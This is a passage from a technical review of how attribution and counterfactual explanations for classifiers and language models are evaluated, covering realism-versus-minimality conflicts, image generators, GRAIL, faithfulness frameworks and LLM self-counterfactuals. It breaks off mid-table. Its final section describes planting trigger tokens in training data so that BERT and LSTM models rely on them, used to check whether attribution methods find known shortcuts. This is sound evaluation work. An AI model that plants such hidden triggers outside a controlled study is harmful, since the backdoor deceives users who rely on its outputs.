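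Replacing the editor made little difference to the scores. With the same judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.60 when FLUX.2 Max made the edits and 0.61 when Gemini 3 Pro Image did. Replacing Qwen3-235B with GPT-5.2, both as the model that picks the details and as the judge, lowered these scores to 0.54 and 0.53. The choice of editor could matter more in a flip test on a classifier, which needs no judge because the classifier's output shows whether the prediction changed. If an edit leaves the original answer valid, a judge can allow for that, but a flip test counts it against the attribution.

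## How validity, minimality and realism conflict

### A feature that cannot change alone

Suppose a model receives two features, x₁ and x₂, but uses only x₁. It predicts 1 when x₁ is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. In the data, x₂ equals x₁ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the two features are nearly equal. For the input (0.8, 0.8), the model predicts 1.

The smallest change that flips the prediction lowers x₁ to just under 0.5, giving (0.49, 0.8). The features are now 0.31 apart, about six standard deviations of the noise, and fewer than one row in a billion would have a gap that large. A realistic counterfactual such as (0.49, 0.49) also requires changing x₂, which the model ignores, and this doubles the total change.

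Suppose an attribution correctly ranks x₁ first, and we test it by letting an editor change only x₁. If "realistic" means a gap of at most three standard deviations, the editor can lower x₁ only to 0.65, which isn't low enough to flip the prediction. x₁ then fails the necessity test even though it is the only feature the model uses. An attribution that wrongly ranks x₂ first also fails, so the test can't distinguish the two attributions. Letting the editor change both features doesn't help, because the prediction then flips regardless of which feature the attribution ranked first.

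Many generators penalise unrealistic inputs instead of forbidding them. A simple version fixes the new x₁ at 0.49 and chooses the new x₂ to minimise

$$|x'_1 - 0.8| + |x'_2 - 0.8| + \mu\,\frac{(x'_2 - x'_1)^2}{2 \times 0.05^2}$$

where μ is the weight on realism. Setting the derivative to zero leaves a gap of 0.0025/μ between the features, up to the original 0.31. With μ = 0.01, x₂ falls from 0.80 to 0.74. With μ = 0.05, it falls to 0.54. How much x₂ changes therefore depends on the researcher's choice of μ and not on the model, and a comparison that treats every changed feature as important would count x₂ whenever it moves.

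### True to the model or true to the data

People who want an explanation to be true to the model prefer (0.49, 0.8) because it isolates what the model uses, while those who want it to be true to the data prefer (0.49, 0.49) because it describes an input that could exist.

The same choice arises inside attribution methods. Suppose the model predicts 1 for half of all inputs, and SHAP fills in x₁ while x₂ stays at 0.8. If it draws x₁ from the whole dataset, x₂ makes no difference to the output, and the Shapley values are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. If it draws only values of x₁ that occur alongside x₂ = 0.8, the model nearly always predicts 1, and each feature gets about 0.25. A test based on one choice will give a lower score to an attribution based on the other, even if both calculations are correct.

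The case for putting faithfulness to the model ahead of realism is strongest in debugging. Imagine that x₂ is the size of a tumour and x₁ is a brightness setting that happened to track it in one hospital. A model that used only x₂ would agree with the flawed model on about 96% of ordinary inputs (if x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1), so realistic inputs would seldom expose the flaw. But the flaw would matter as soon as another hospital used different settings. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that a poor-quality image that correctly reveals the features a classifier uses is more valuable than a high-quality image that doesn't.

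The case for keeping counterfactuals close to the data is strongest when someone has to act on the explanation. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) want rejected loan applicants who follow the advice to end up with credit profiles like those of people who repaid their loans. Advice to reach a credit profile that nobody has ever had is of little use to an applicant.

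There is also a technical argument for keeping counterfactuals close to the data. Hase and colleagues argue that a neural network's output on an out-of-distribution input such as (0.49, 0.8) may depend on the random seed. That output still matters, however, if the correlation might break after deployment.

### What the measures of realism miss

A common measure of realism for text is likelihood, the average log probability that a language model gives each word in its context. The average can hide a single bad edit. If a 200-word review has an average negative log probability of 3, replacing a word that scores 3 with an absurd one that scores 12 raises the average only to 3.045. Likelihood also favours bland, repetitive wording over the way people write.

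For tabular data, researchers can estimate the density of the data around a counterfactual or measure its distance to the nearest real row. With enough data, both methods would flag (0.49, 0.8). Checking each feature's range would not, because both values are ordinary and only their combination is unusual. With many features, density is hard to estimate and the nearest-row distance becomes less sensitive. In a table with 50 columns, ordinary differences in the other 48 can outweigh the effect of one impossible pair on that distance.

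Altmeyer and colleagues use the average distance from a counterfactual x′ to real members of the target class, X⁺:

$$\mathrm{IP}(x', X^+) = \frac{1}{|X^+|}\sum_{x \in X^+} \mathrm{dist}(x', x)$$

Lower values of the measure are supposed to mean more realistic inputs, but it favours the middle of a class even when the middle is empty. If the target class forms a ring of radius 1, and distance is the sum of absolute differences, as in the paper, then the centre is on average 1.27 from the points on the ring. Each point on the ring is on average at least 1.6 from the others, so the empty centre scores as more realistic than any member of the class.

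Their other measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares a whole set of counterfactuals with a set of real examples, and its true value is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It handles the ring correctly, but it can't score a single counterfactual. It also conflicts with minimality almost by definition. Minimal counterfactuals gather just past the decision boundary, so as a set they don't resemble the target class, even if each is an ordinary input.

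For images, the standard score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and spread of a pretrained network's activations on the counterfactuals with those on a set of real images. FID is also a score for sets, and it inherits the network's weaknesses. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* that FID is insensitive to adversarial artefacts, so they add a robust FID, which uses a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations.

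### Realism, closeness and flip rates for images

Zaher and colleagues compared five ways of generating counterfactuals for classifiers of animal photographs. All five search among the codes that an image generator, StyleGAN2, turns into pictures. REVISE applies Wachter's objective to the codes, with a penalty on pixel changes, and VSGD drops that penalty. RSGD and RSGD-C adjust each step for how the generator stretches distances, which RSGD measures in pixels and RSGD-C measures in the classifier's features.

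Their own method, PCG, starts with a path of images from the original to a real photograph of the target class. It smooths the path so that the features of a robust network change gradually along it. Then it moves the end of the path towards the original while keeping the target prediction, and periodically cuts the path off at the point closest to the original that the classifier already assigns to the target class.

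In the table below, LPIPS measures minimality as the distance between the original and the counterfactual in a network's features. Lower is better in every column except the flip rate.

| Method | FID | Robust FID | LPIPS | Robust LPIPS | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 98% |
| VSGD | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 92% |
| RSGD | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 96% |
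| RSGD-C | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 94% |
| PCG | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 95% |

The flip rates are nearly equal, and the method with the highest flip rate has the worst robust FID. The ranking also depends on the realism measure. RSGD and RSGD-C have almost the same FID, but their robust FIDs differ by almost ten points, and REVISE is better than VSGD on one measure and worse on the other. PCG's large lead on the robust measures is less surprising because it optimises distances in a robust network, but it also leads on the standard measures.

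Minimality depends on the measure in the same way. REVISE made smaller changes than PCG by Euclidean pixel distance (0.73 against 1.14), but its changes were almost nine times as large as PCG's by distance in the features of a separate robust network (2.70 against 0.31).

Restricting the search to images that a generator can produce doesn't rule out adversarial perturbations. Zaher and colleagues and Bender and colleagues both stress that a realistic image can still fool a classifier through some local quirk. To measure this, Bender and colleagues distill the classifier, which means training a new network to imitate its outputs. Their non-adversarial rate is the share of counterfactuals that also flip the new network's prediction.

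They compared their own generator, SCE, with three existing ones. All four are based on diffusion models. SCE follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier, resets the parts of the image that don't need to change, and blocks edits it has already used, so a second counterfactual must differ from the first. These results are percentages for three classifiers. The "smiling" classifier learned from portraits with an added mark, like a copyright tag, that correlates with smiling. The "tumour" classifier learned from tissue images where all malignant samples came from one hospital and all benign ones from another.

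| Method | Smiling: flipped | Smiling: non-adversarial | Blond hair: flipped | Blond hair: non-adversarial | Tumour: flipped | Tumour: non-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 51.0 | 80.4 | 56.5 | 29.2 |
| DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 92.0 | 64.1 | 93.0 | 44.6 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 75.0 | 52.3 | 77.5 | 60.0 |
| SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 97.8 | 53.0 | 100.0 |

DiME flipped 88.5% of the smiling classifier's predictions, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over to the copy, so flips carried over for 11% of all inputs. For tumours, SCE had the lowest flip rate but the highest share of all inputs with a flip that carried over.

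The non-adversarial rate probably favours SCE, since the metric and the method both depend on distilled copies of the classifier. It also favours explanations that reflect the data over those that reflect the model, because it penalises edits that flip only the original classifier, even though these edits show what that classifier is sensitive to.

Bender and colleagues also ran a more independent check, testing whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. They gave the counterfactuals to a simulated user who knew the right answers and proposed corrections to the training data, and then retrained the model. Retraining with SCE's counterfactuals removed 69.6% of the smiling classifier's errors, compared with 37.8% for ACE's and 3.0% for DiME's. ACE had flipped far fewer predictions than DiME, so the flip rate was a poor guide to which method revealed the flaw.

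Realism can also help expose a flaw. Bender and colleagues trained another classifier on artificial images of a grey square. It was supposed to judge the square's brightness but learned to use the background. SCE's counterfactuals removed 93.4% of the classifier's errors. Without the diffusion model that keeps edits realistic, the figure fell to 32.8%, and the non-adversarial rate fell from 96.1% to 41.4%. The unrestricted edits had apparently exploited quirks of the network rather than its use of the background.

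Minimal distance can be misleading for images too. If a face is on the border between "smiling" and "serious", a faint change to many unrelated pixels will flip the prediction. Bender and colleagues argue that a distinct change to the mouth is easier to understand, so they prefer changing few meaningful features to changing the image as little as possible. Their counterfactuals for "blond" either darken the hair or make the face look more masculine, for example by adding a beard, which suggests that the classifier also uses signs of gender.

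A single realistic edit often merges such features. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) tested a diffusion autoencoder, a generator that moves every image in the direction that most directly crosses the classifier's boundary. In their portraits, blond hair correlates with gender and make-up, so the edit can change all three, much as (0.49, 0.49) changes both x₁ and x₂. On "blond", 95.4% of the autoencoder's flips were non-adversarial, but its counterfactuals removed only 5.0% of the classifier's errors, with a standard deviation of 13.8 points over four runs.

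Their alternative, DiDAE, represents an image as separate components, such as hair colour, and changes one at a time by moving it to the end of its observed range. This keeps the component plausible by itself, but its combination with the others may not be plausible. The 2026 study calls the usual quality scores necessary but not sufficient, and gives most weight to how many errors the counterfactuals remove. That measure also varies between studies. On the grey squares, DiME's counterfactuals removed 9.3% of errors in the 2025 study and 69.1% in the 2026 one.

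### Realism according to the model

REVISE uses an autoencoder, a separate network that learns what the data look like. In the example with x₁ and x₂, such a network would steer the search towards (0.49, 0.49), and the result would hide that the model ignores x₂. In 2024, Altmeyer and three colleagues introduced ECCCo (Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals), a generator that derives its standard of realism from the classifier instead.

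ECCCo reinterprets the classifier as a model of the data. The energy of an input for a class is minus the score that the classifier gives to that class, so low energy means that the classifier considers the input a strong example. In simplified form, the search for a counterfactual x′ with target class y⁺ minimises

$$\text{loss}\big(f(x'), y^+\big) + \lambda_1\,\|x' - x\|_1 + \lambda_2\,E_\theta(x', y^+), \qquad E_\theta(x', y^+) = -\,\text{score}_{y^+}(x')$$

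The original version had another penalty, based on conformal prediction, which lists the classes that can't be ruled out at a chosen confidence level. The penalty favoured inputs with short lists. Altmeyer and colleagues dropped it in 2026 because they had found that the energy term mattered most.

For the model that uses only x₁, the energy doesn't depend on x₂, so ECCCo may push x₁ well below 0.5 but leaves x₂ unchanged. The resulting input is unrealistic, which shows that the model never learned how the features are related. Altmeyer and colleagues describe ECCCo's counterfactuals as plausible if and only if what the model has learned about the data is plausible. They call this property faithfulness, applying the word to counterfactuals rather than attributions. ECCCo is limited because an ordinary classifier learns to separate classes, not to recognise typical inputs, so its scores can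 be high far from any data.

With such a generator, the way to get realistic counterfactuals is to change the model. Counterfactual training, the subject of the 2026 paper, generates counterfactuals while the model is learning and adds a penalty

$$E_\theta(x^+, y^+) - E_\theta(x', y^+)$$

where x⁺ is a real example of the target class. Reducing the penalty raises the class score of real examples and lowers that of the counterfactuals, until the counterfactuals look like real examples and the two effects balance. The training also takes unfinished counterfactuals, which have changed only slightly, and teaches the model not to be fooled by them.

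The table gives the share of counterfactuals that reached the target class with each kind of training, and how much counterfactual training reduced the two measures of implausibility. Circles and Overlapping are artificial datasets.

| Dataset | Validity, ordinary training | Validity, counterfactual training | Reduction in average distance | Reduction in MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.2% (not significant) | 34% |
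| Credit default | 1.00 | 0.72 | 10% | 50% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 1.00 | 0.94 | 11% | 25% |
| California housing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 11% | 63% |
| Overlapping | 0.98 | 0.86 | −2% (not significant) | −28% (not significant) |
| Circles | 0.51 | 1.00 | 59% | 94% |

On Adult, validity fell by 31 percentage points, while the average distance to real examples barely changed. But both measures improved on California housing with no loss of validity, and validity nearly doubled on Circles, so realism and validity don't always trade off. Averaged over all nine datasets, validity fell only from 0.94 to 0.91.

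Altmeyer and colleagues don't regard the lost validity as a defect. The training stops small, adversarial edits from reaching the target class, and a longer search would find more of the valid counterfactuals that remain. In a test of attributions, the flip rate can therefore fall because the model has become more robust, even if the attributions are as good as before. The method also produces a different model, as retraining did in earlier tests.

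### Language models that edit their own inputs

Validity and minimality conflict in practice when the generator has no information about where the decision boundary is. In principle they shouldn't conflict, because a minimal counterfactual is by definition the closest input that flips the prediction.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) measured this by asking seven language models for counterfactuals to their own predictions. In one task, the models predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The task used only 80 ages and 24 levels of education, so the researchers could collect a model's prediction for all 1,920 combinations and look up the closest one with the opposite prediction. They checked each counterfactual in a new conversation, where the model couldn't see its earlier answer.

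When the prompt only asked for a counterfactual, 97.14% of the counterfactuals were valid on average. Validity fell to 36.30% when the prompt asked for the smallest possible change and explained how distance would be measured. Across this task and two others, on house prices and heart disease, the models found a closest counterfactual 2.89% of the time with the simple prompt and 14.9% of the time with the stricter one.

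With the simple prompt, the models made larger changes than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave valid counterfactuals every time on all three tasks, but on income they went beyond the closest valid one by an average of 16% of the dataset's span, equivalent to about 25 years of age with education unchanged. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house allowed (four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet) 46% of the time. Such an answer changes nearly every feature, so readers can learn almost nothing from it about which ones the model relies on. When asked for minimal changes, o3 gave valid counterfactuals only about 40% of the time, but these overshot by just 1 to 2%.

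Mayne and colleagues rechecked failed counterfactuals from Llama 3.3 70B on income, and 91.4% still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction prompt, so unstable predictions were not the main cause. Trouble with the distance formula can't explain the result for o3, which picked the closest of four options in all 1,000 trials. In 30 reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly tried to predict its own answer to the edited input, and it often reasoned as if another model were making the prediction. But telling it to predict its own answers raised validity on house prices only from 21.44% to 23.34%.

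These tasks include every combination of features, even odd ones such as a 500-square-foot house with five bedrooms. The smallest edit that flips the prediction may therefore produce an unrealistic house, and a model that avoided such houses would lose points for minimality. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

An earlier study, *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025), found that validity varied greatly with the task. With a simple prompt, validity on film reviews ranged from 42 to 99% across seven models. On school maths problems, where the model had to rewrite the problem so that its answer became a given number, validity with the same kind of prompt was at most 13%. In one example, the target was 25, the rewritten problem's correct answer was 22, and the model answered 26. A second prompt asked the model to identify the decisive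 parts of the input and then change only those. With this prompt, the lowest validity on film reviews fell to 24%, but one Mistral model's validity on maths rose from 0 to over 70%.

The maths results also show why the check needs a new conversation. With the simple prompt, the same Mistral model's validity rose from 0% to 86% when the conversation still contained the original answer and the rewriting request, possibly because the model could repeat the target number. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to do better, but in their results for simple prompts, the larger of two models from the same family had higher validity in 12 of 18 comparisons.

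*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, from 2026, also found that larger models did better. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. On film reviews, it went from 4% for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 89% for the one with 70 billion, averaged over three ways of prompting. The prompts asked for minimal edits, so the largest models seemed at first to avoid the conflict that Mayne and colleagues found.

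But the 2026 study measured closeness to the original, and nobody knows the smallest edit that would have flipped the prediction for each review. With the basic prompt, the largest Qwen model flipped 94% of its predictions with an average closeness of 0.78, which corresponds to changing roughly a fifth of the text, but much smaller edits might have worked. Reviews are also easier in one respect, since a model can swap "dull" for "engaging" without locating its decision boundary exactly, while an income prediction may depend on a difference of a few years in age.

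Asking the model to list the decisive words and then change only those gave the closest edits in 15 of 20 settings but didn't consistently raise the flip rate. For the largest Qwen model, closeness rose to 0.89 and the flip rate fell to 83%. For the largest Llama model, closeness rose from 0.88 to 0.92 and the flip rate rose from 82% to 89%. Validity and minimality therefore often conflict, but not always, even with the same prompts.

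### How hard the search is

Mayne and colleagues could find the closest counterfactual by checking every input, but this is impossible for most models. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) review what computer scientists have proved about the general problem. They state it as the yes-or-no question of whether a change of size at most k can give the input x the desired class.

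The problem is computationally hard for most single models and for ensembles, which combine many models. A typical result is that it is NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with input size unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Artelt and colleagues add proofs that, under certain assumptions, even guaranteeing a cost within some factor of the minimum is hard. These results concern the worst case, so many individual searches may still be easy. Almost all existing results also assume yes-or-no features.

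For some models, such as decision trees, a program can find the smallest valid edit exactly. A tree divides the input space into boxes and gives each box one class, so the program can find the point nearest the original input in each box with the desired class and keep the closest. This can be harder for a random forest, which combines the boxes of many trees, because the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

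Requiring realism seems to make the search harder. One way to require it is to add a function π that returns 1 for plausible inputs and 0 for all others, and accept only counterfactuals for which π is 1. The model that uses only x₁ is a decision tree with a single split, and the shortcut finds (0.49, 0.8) at once, but π is 0 for that point. The program would then have to search the rest of the box, and π can be as complicated as any classifier. Artelt and colleagues report that plausibility requirements appear to make the problem hard, though few studies have examined them.

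Most generators use gradients or evolutionary search, which can miss closer counterfactuals, as PGD can. When such a search finds nothing, the researcher can't tell whether it missed a counterfactual or whether none exists, as when the editor can change only x₁ and must keep the input realistic.

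## How far the generator decides the score, and how to check the tests

A counterfactual test scores an attribution by what a generator can do with the features the attribution selects, so the score depends partly on the generator. The generator's effect varies by dataset. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran their test on the fine-tuned Gemma model with three editors as generators. On film reviews, changing the editor moved an attribution's score by at most 3.3 percentage points, while the best and worst attributions were 11 to 15 points apart. On news articles, the editor mattered about as much as the attribution. Changing the editor moved scores by 1.0 to 2.9 points, and the best and worst attributions were 2 to 4 points apart.

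Those editors were all language models trained on the same task. Replacements that differ in kind can have a much larger effect.

### Two replacements, opposite rankings

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares two replacements on time series, including electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Its attribution method, also called GRAIL, scores regions of a signal, such as the tall spike in each heartbeat, instead of single time points. The method replaces regions with new content from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. The new content must join up with the signal on either side. GRAIL averages the effects of these replacements over many combinations of regions, using a variant of the Shapley value.

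The test compares each region's score, φᵣ, with the effect of replacing that region alone:

$$F_R = \text{rank correlation over regions } r \text{ between } \phi_r \text{ and } f(x) - f\big(R(x, r)\big)$$

R(x, r) is the signal after the replacement R has overwritten region r. Menadjiev and colleagues calculated this twice for every attribution method. The first time, R was realistic regeneration, the kind of replacement that GRAIL itself uses. The second time, R spliced in filler without trying to make the result look like a real signal. They compared GRAIL with twelve other methods, and the table shows the best of the twelve in each column:

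| Dataset | GRAIL, regenerated | Best other method, regenerated | GRAIL, spliced | Best other method, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth (artificial) | 0.872 | −0.114 | −0.184 | 0.568 |
| Mixed (artificial) | 0.921 | 0.646 | 0.219 | 0.385 |
| ECG | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.517 |
| LUDB (ECG with age and sex) | 0.657 | 0.463 | 0.535 | 0.611 |
| FordA (engine sensor) | 0.864 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.410 |
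| Wafer (factory sensor) | 0.542 | 0.113 | −0.079 | 0.335 |

On Synth, switching the replacement from regeneration to splicing reverses the sign of every method's correlation. GRAIL's goes from strongly positive to negative, and those of the other twelve methods go from negative to positive.

With splicing on real data, eight of the twelve other methods beat GRAIL on ECG, and all twelve beat it on FordA. These results don't support Menadjiev and colleagues' claim that GRAIL still wins in this setting. Their discussion of ECG compares GRAIL with only two of the twelve methods, one that beats GRAIL by 0.028 and one that GRAIL beats by 0.039.

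A reversal like the one on Synth can happen even when all the attributions are exact. In the earlier linear model with weights (3, 1, 0.5) and input (0.2, 1.5, 0.2), replacing the features with zero, one at a time, lowers the output by 0.6, 1.5 and 0.1. Replacing them with the values (−0.8, 1.3, −0.4), which might come from a typical member of another class, lowers it by 3.0, 0.2 and 0.3. An attribution made up of the first three reductions has a rank correlation of 1 when the test uses zeros and −0.5 when it uses the other values. An attribution made up of the second three has a rank correlation of −0.5 with zeros and 1 with the other values.

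### Teaching to the test

An attribution has an advantage when the test removes features the same way the attribution did. Menadjiev and colleagues call this "teaching to the test". They apply the phrase mainly to competing methods, many of which replace regions with averages or other fixed filler and do well when the test uses splicing. The same reasoning applies to GRAIL's lead when the test uses regeneration. Greedy-AS had this advantage on Robustness-S, and so did leave-one-out erasure on comprehensiveness.

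However, a method can share an operation with the test and still score badly. Menadjiev and colleagues also trained a neural network to produce attributions quickly. On Synth with regeneration, this network scored −0.183 when trained with spliced signals and −0.195 when trained with regenerated ones, while the slow version of GRAIL scored 0.620 on the same inputs. A different network, trained to copy the slow version's scores directly, scored 0.556 on its own test inputs. So the high scores on Synth show that GRAIL accurately estimates the effects of its own replacement, but they are much weaker evidence that this replacement is the right one for explaining the model.

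For some features, a researcher can check the attribution without a generator. LUDB's classifier predicts whether a patient has an enlarged left ventricle from an ECG and the patient's age and sex. GRAIL gave age an average score of 1.265 in log-odds. When Menadjiev and colleagues changed only the age, setting it to the median of a reference group, the output moved by 1.149 on average. The two figures are close, but they are averages over 40 patients and could hide larger errors for individuals.

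Menadjiev and colleagues recommend reporting results for both replacements. This shows readers when a ranking depends on which replacement is used, but not which ranking to believe.

### A high score from a poorly fitting generator

One reason to prefer regeneration is that its signals are supposed to be realistic. Menadjiev and colleagues tested whether they are. If a generator describes the data correctly, real values should fall below its predicted median half the time, below its predicted tenth percentile a tenth of the time, and so on. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between these expected shares and the actual ones, so it is zero for perfect calibration.

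The distance was 0.23 to 0.27 on ECG and 0.39 to 0.40 on Synth. These distances are large. If the generator had the right average and only its spread were wrong, a distance of 0.23 would mean the spread was about three times too wide or too narrow, and 0.39 would mean about nine times.

Menadjiev and colleagues conclude that a high faithfulness score is weak evidence of a good generator, probably because the same generator is used to compute both the attribution and the test result it is correlated with. If the generator produces unrealistic heartbeats, the attribution and the test both measure the model's response to unrealistic heartbeats, and they can still agree. The paper also concludes that the generator is miscalibrated exactly where its attributions look most faithful. This is less certain, because the two datasets they checked have high scores, but so do Mixed and FordA, which they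 did not check.

The generator also fits Synth worse than ECG by other measures. On one distance measure, regenerated regions differed from the originals by 2.24 for Synth and 0.36 for ECG. Synth's background is independent random noise, which the generator's smooth curves fit badly. GRAIL has its largest lead among the artificial datasets on Synth, where it is doubtful that the regenerated regions are "realistic".

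Replacing the generator changed the scores too. In a separate run on 40 Synth inputs, Menadjiev and colleagues computed GRAIL's attributions with three generators:

| Generator | Score, regenerated | Score, spliced |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.662 | −0.092 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.610 | 0.335 |
| Diffusion model | 0.430 | 0.439 |

The diffusion model had a much smaller computing budget, so its first score is probably too low. Menadjiev and colleagues think that the two learned generators drift towards signals like those splicing produces. Another possibility is that the generators model Synth's noisy background better than smooth curves do. The calibration check can't show which explanation is right, because it needs a probability for each signal, and these two generators don't readily provide one.

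Some choices hardly affect the score even though they change what the attribution means. GRAIL can draw its replacement values from healthy patients, the predicted class, the foil class or everyone. On Synth, with the correct regions given, these options scored between 0.620 and 0.638. The reason to prefer one of them therefore has to come from the user's question, such as why a heartbeat was classified as abnormal rather than normal.

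### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, offer a way to say exactly where two tests differ. They split a test into three parts:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

Here e is the explanation, x the input, and s the model's score for the class it predicted. The distribution ν determines the comparisons, which are the altered inputs. The assessment ℓ turns the model's response to each one into a value, and the aggregation 𝒜 combines the values into a single result. For comprehensiveness on the film review, the comparison is the review without "superb", the assessment is the drop from 0.90 to 0.35, and there is nothing to combine. GRAIL's two sets of results differ only in their comparisons, with the same assessment and aggregation.

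Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing criteria in this form. They also used a model with four yes-or-no features to prove that three common criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The model gives the input (1, 1, 1, 1) a score of 20. Setting one feature to zero lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Because the features interact strongly, the score is 1 when only features 1 and 2 are kept, 7 with only features 2 and 3, and 6 with only features 3 and 4.

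| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1, 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2, 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity here is the average squared difference between an attribution's scores and the actual effects of changing one feature at a time. A different attribution scores best on each of the three criteria, even though all three use the same model, input and replacement value. Realistic inputs alone would therefore not make the tests agree.

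To add a flip test to this example, we can divide the scores by 20 to get probabilities and assume the model keeps its prediction when the probability is at least 0.5. Changing feature 1 lowers the probability to 0.40, so the first attribution flips the prediction with one feature. The other attributions rank features 2 and 3 first, and changing only one of these leaves the probability at 0.85 or 0.90, respectively. A test that counts the features needed for a flip agrees with infidelity here. Changing the top two features flips the prediction for all three attributions, so the flip rate at k = 2 can't separate them.

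Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements usually arise because it's unclear what an attribution score means about the model, not because one test measures faithfulness badly. A high score might mean that changing the feature would alter the output, or that the feature accounts for a large share of it. Test designers have to choose which meaning to test, based on how people will use the explanation.

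Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values, measured against an approved applicant. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the two interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed reason.

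If the applicant missed approval by 3.5, each of the two unnamed factors would be a but-for cause of the refusal, and neither of the named ones would be. The notice would therefore score lower on a single-feature necessity test. Shanklin and colleagues think the Shapley ranking is a poor fit for helping applicants find errors and improve their applications, but they don't propose ranking by individual effects as the rule. When either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so individual effects would give neither any credit.

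The choice of comparison has firmer support, at least for loans, where there is a reason to prefer near-minimal counterfactuals over distant ones. A notice explains why the lender refused credit instead of granting it, and one of the regulator's example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference applicant close to the decision boundary. The bank's researchers allow this, but their worked example uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

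### Whether a search for a flip fits the framework

A test fits the framework only if its comparisons depend solely on the input, the explanation and reference information fixed beforehand, with no further use of the model's score. Shanklin and colleagues impose this condition to keep the choice of inputs separate from the judgement of the model's response. They don't discuss tests that search for a flip, so applying the condition to those tests is an inference.

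The PGD search that Hsieh and colleagues used for Robustness-S breaks the condition because it follows the model's gradients to choose each new input. MiCE and DiCE also break it, because MiCE keeps the edits that come closest to flipping the model's prediction, and DiCE adjusts its counterfactuals until the model's output reaches the target.

Robustness-S itself can satisfy the condition, because listing every possible perturbation of the chosen features doesn't require the model. The assessment can assign each perturbation minus its length if it causes a flip and a very low value if it doesn't, and the aggregation can take the highest value. PGD then approximates a well-defined quantity. The counts of counterfactuals that Mothilal and colleagues used are harder to fit to the condition, because they depend on which counterfactuals the search returns.

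The editor test of Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also seems to fit. The editor fills the blanks without feedback from the predictor, and stopping at the first flip saves work without changing the score. The score would be the same if the editor wrote all five versions, with 10 to 50% of the words blanked out, before the predictor was run on any of them. Each version that flips the prediction gets the negative of its percentage of blanks, and each failure gets −50. If the versions with 30, 40 and 50% blanks succeed, the five values are −50, −50, −30, −40 and −50. The highest is −30, which is the test's score with the sign reversed. The predictor does determine the foil, but only from the original text, so the foil doesn't depend on the attribution.

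Researchers can use the condition to tell when a bad result might come from the search, and should then run a second search before blaming the attribution. A test that meets the condition isn't necessarily good, since even painting pixels grey meets it easily.

### Planted shortcuts

One way to check a test is to give it attributions whose quality is already known. A model with a planted shortcut is one source of such attributions. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) insert tokens that never occur in ordinary text and let them determine the label. The simplest shortcut is a single token for each class. A harder one uses a pair of tokens whose order determines the class. Adding the examples with shortcuts to the ordinary training data makes the dataset 20% larger.

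Bastings and colleagues then check that the model uses the shortcut. A model trained on the mixed data has to classify nearly every text with a shortcut correctly, and their models got at least 99.7% right. A model trained only on ordinary data should do no better than chance on the same texts, and theirs got 50%. Together, these results show that the planted tokens are the only useful evidence for those texts' labels.

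The measure of an attribution is its precision, the share of planted tokens among its top-ranked ones. The table gives results for film reviews from SST-2. The LSTM is a recurrent network. The integrated gradients in this table used special tokens as the baseline:

| Attribution | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
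| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
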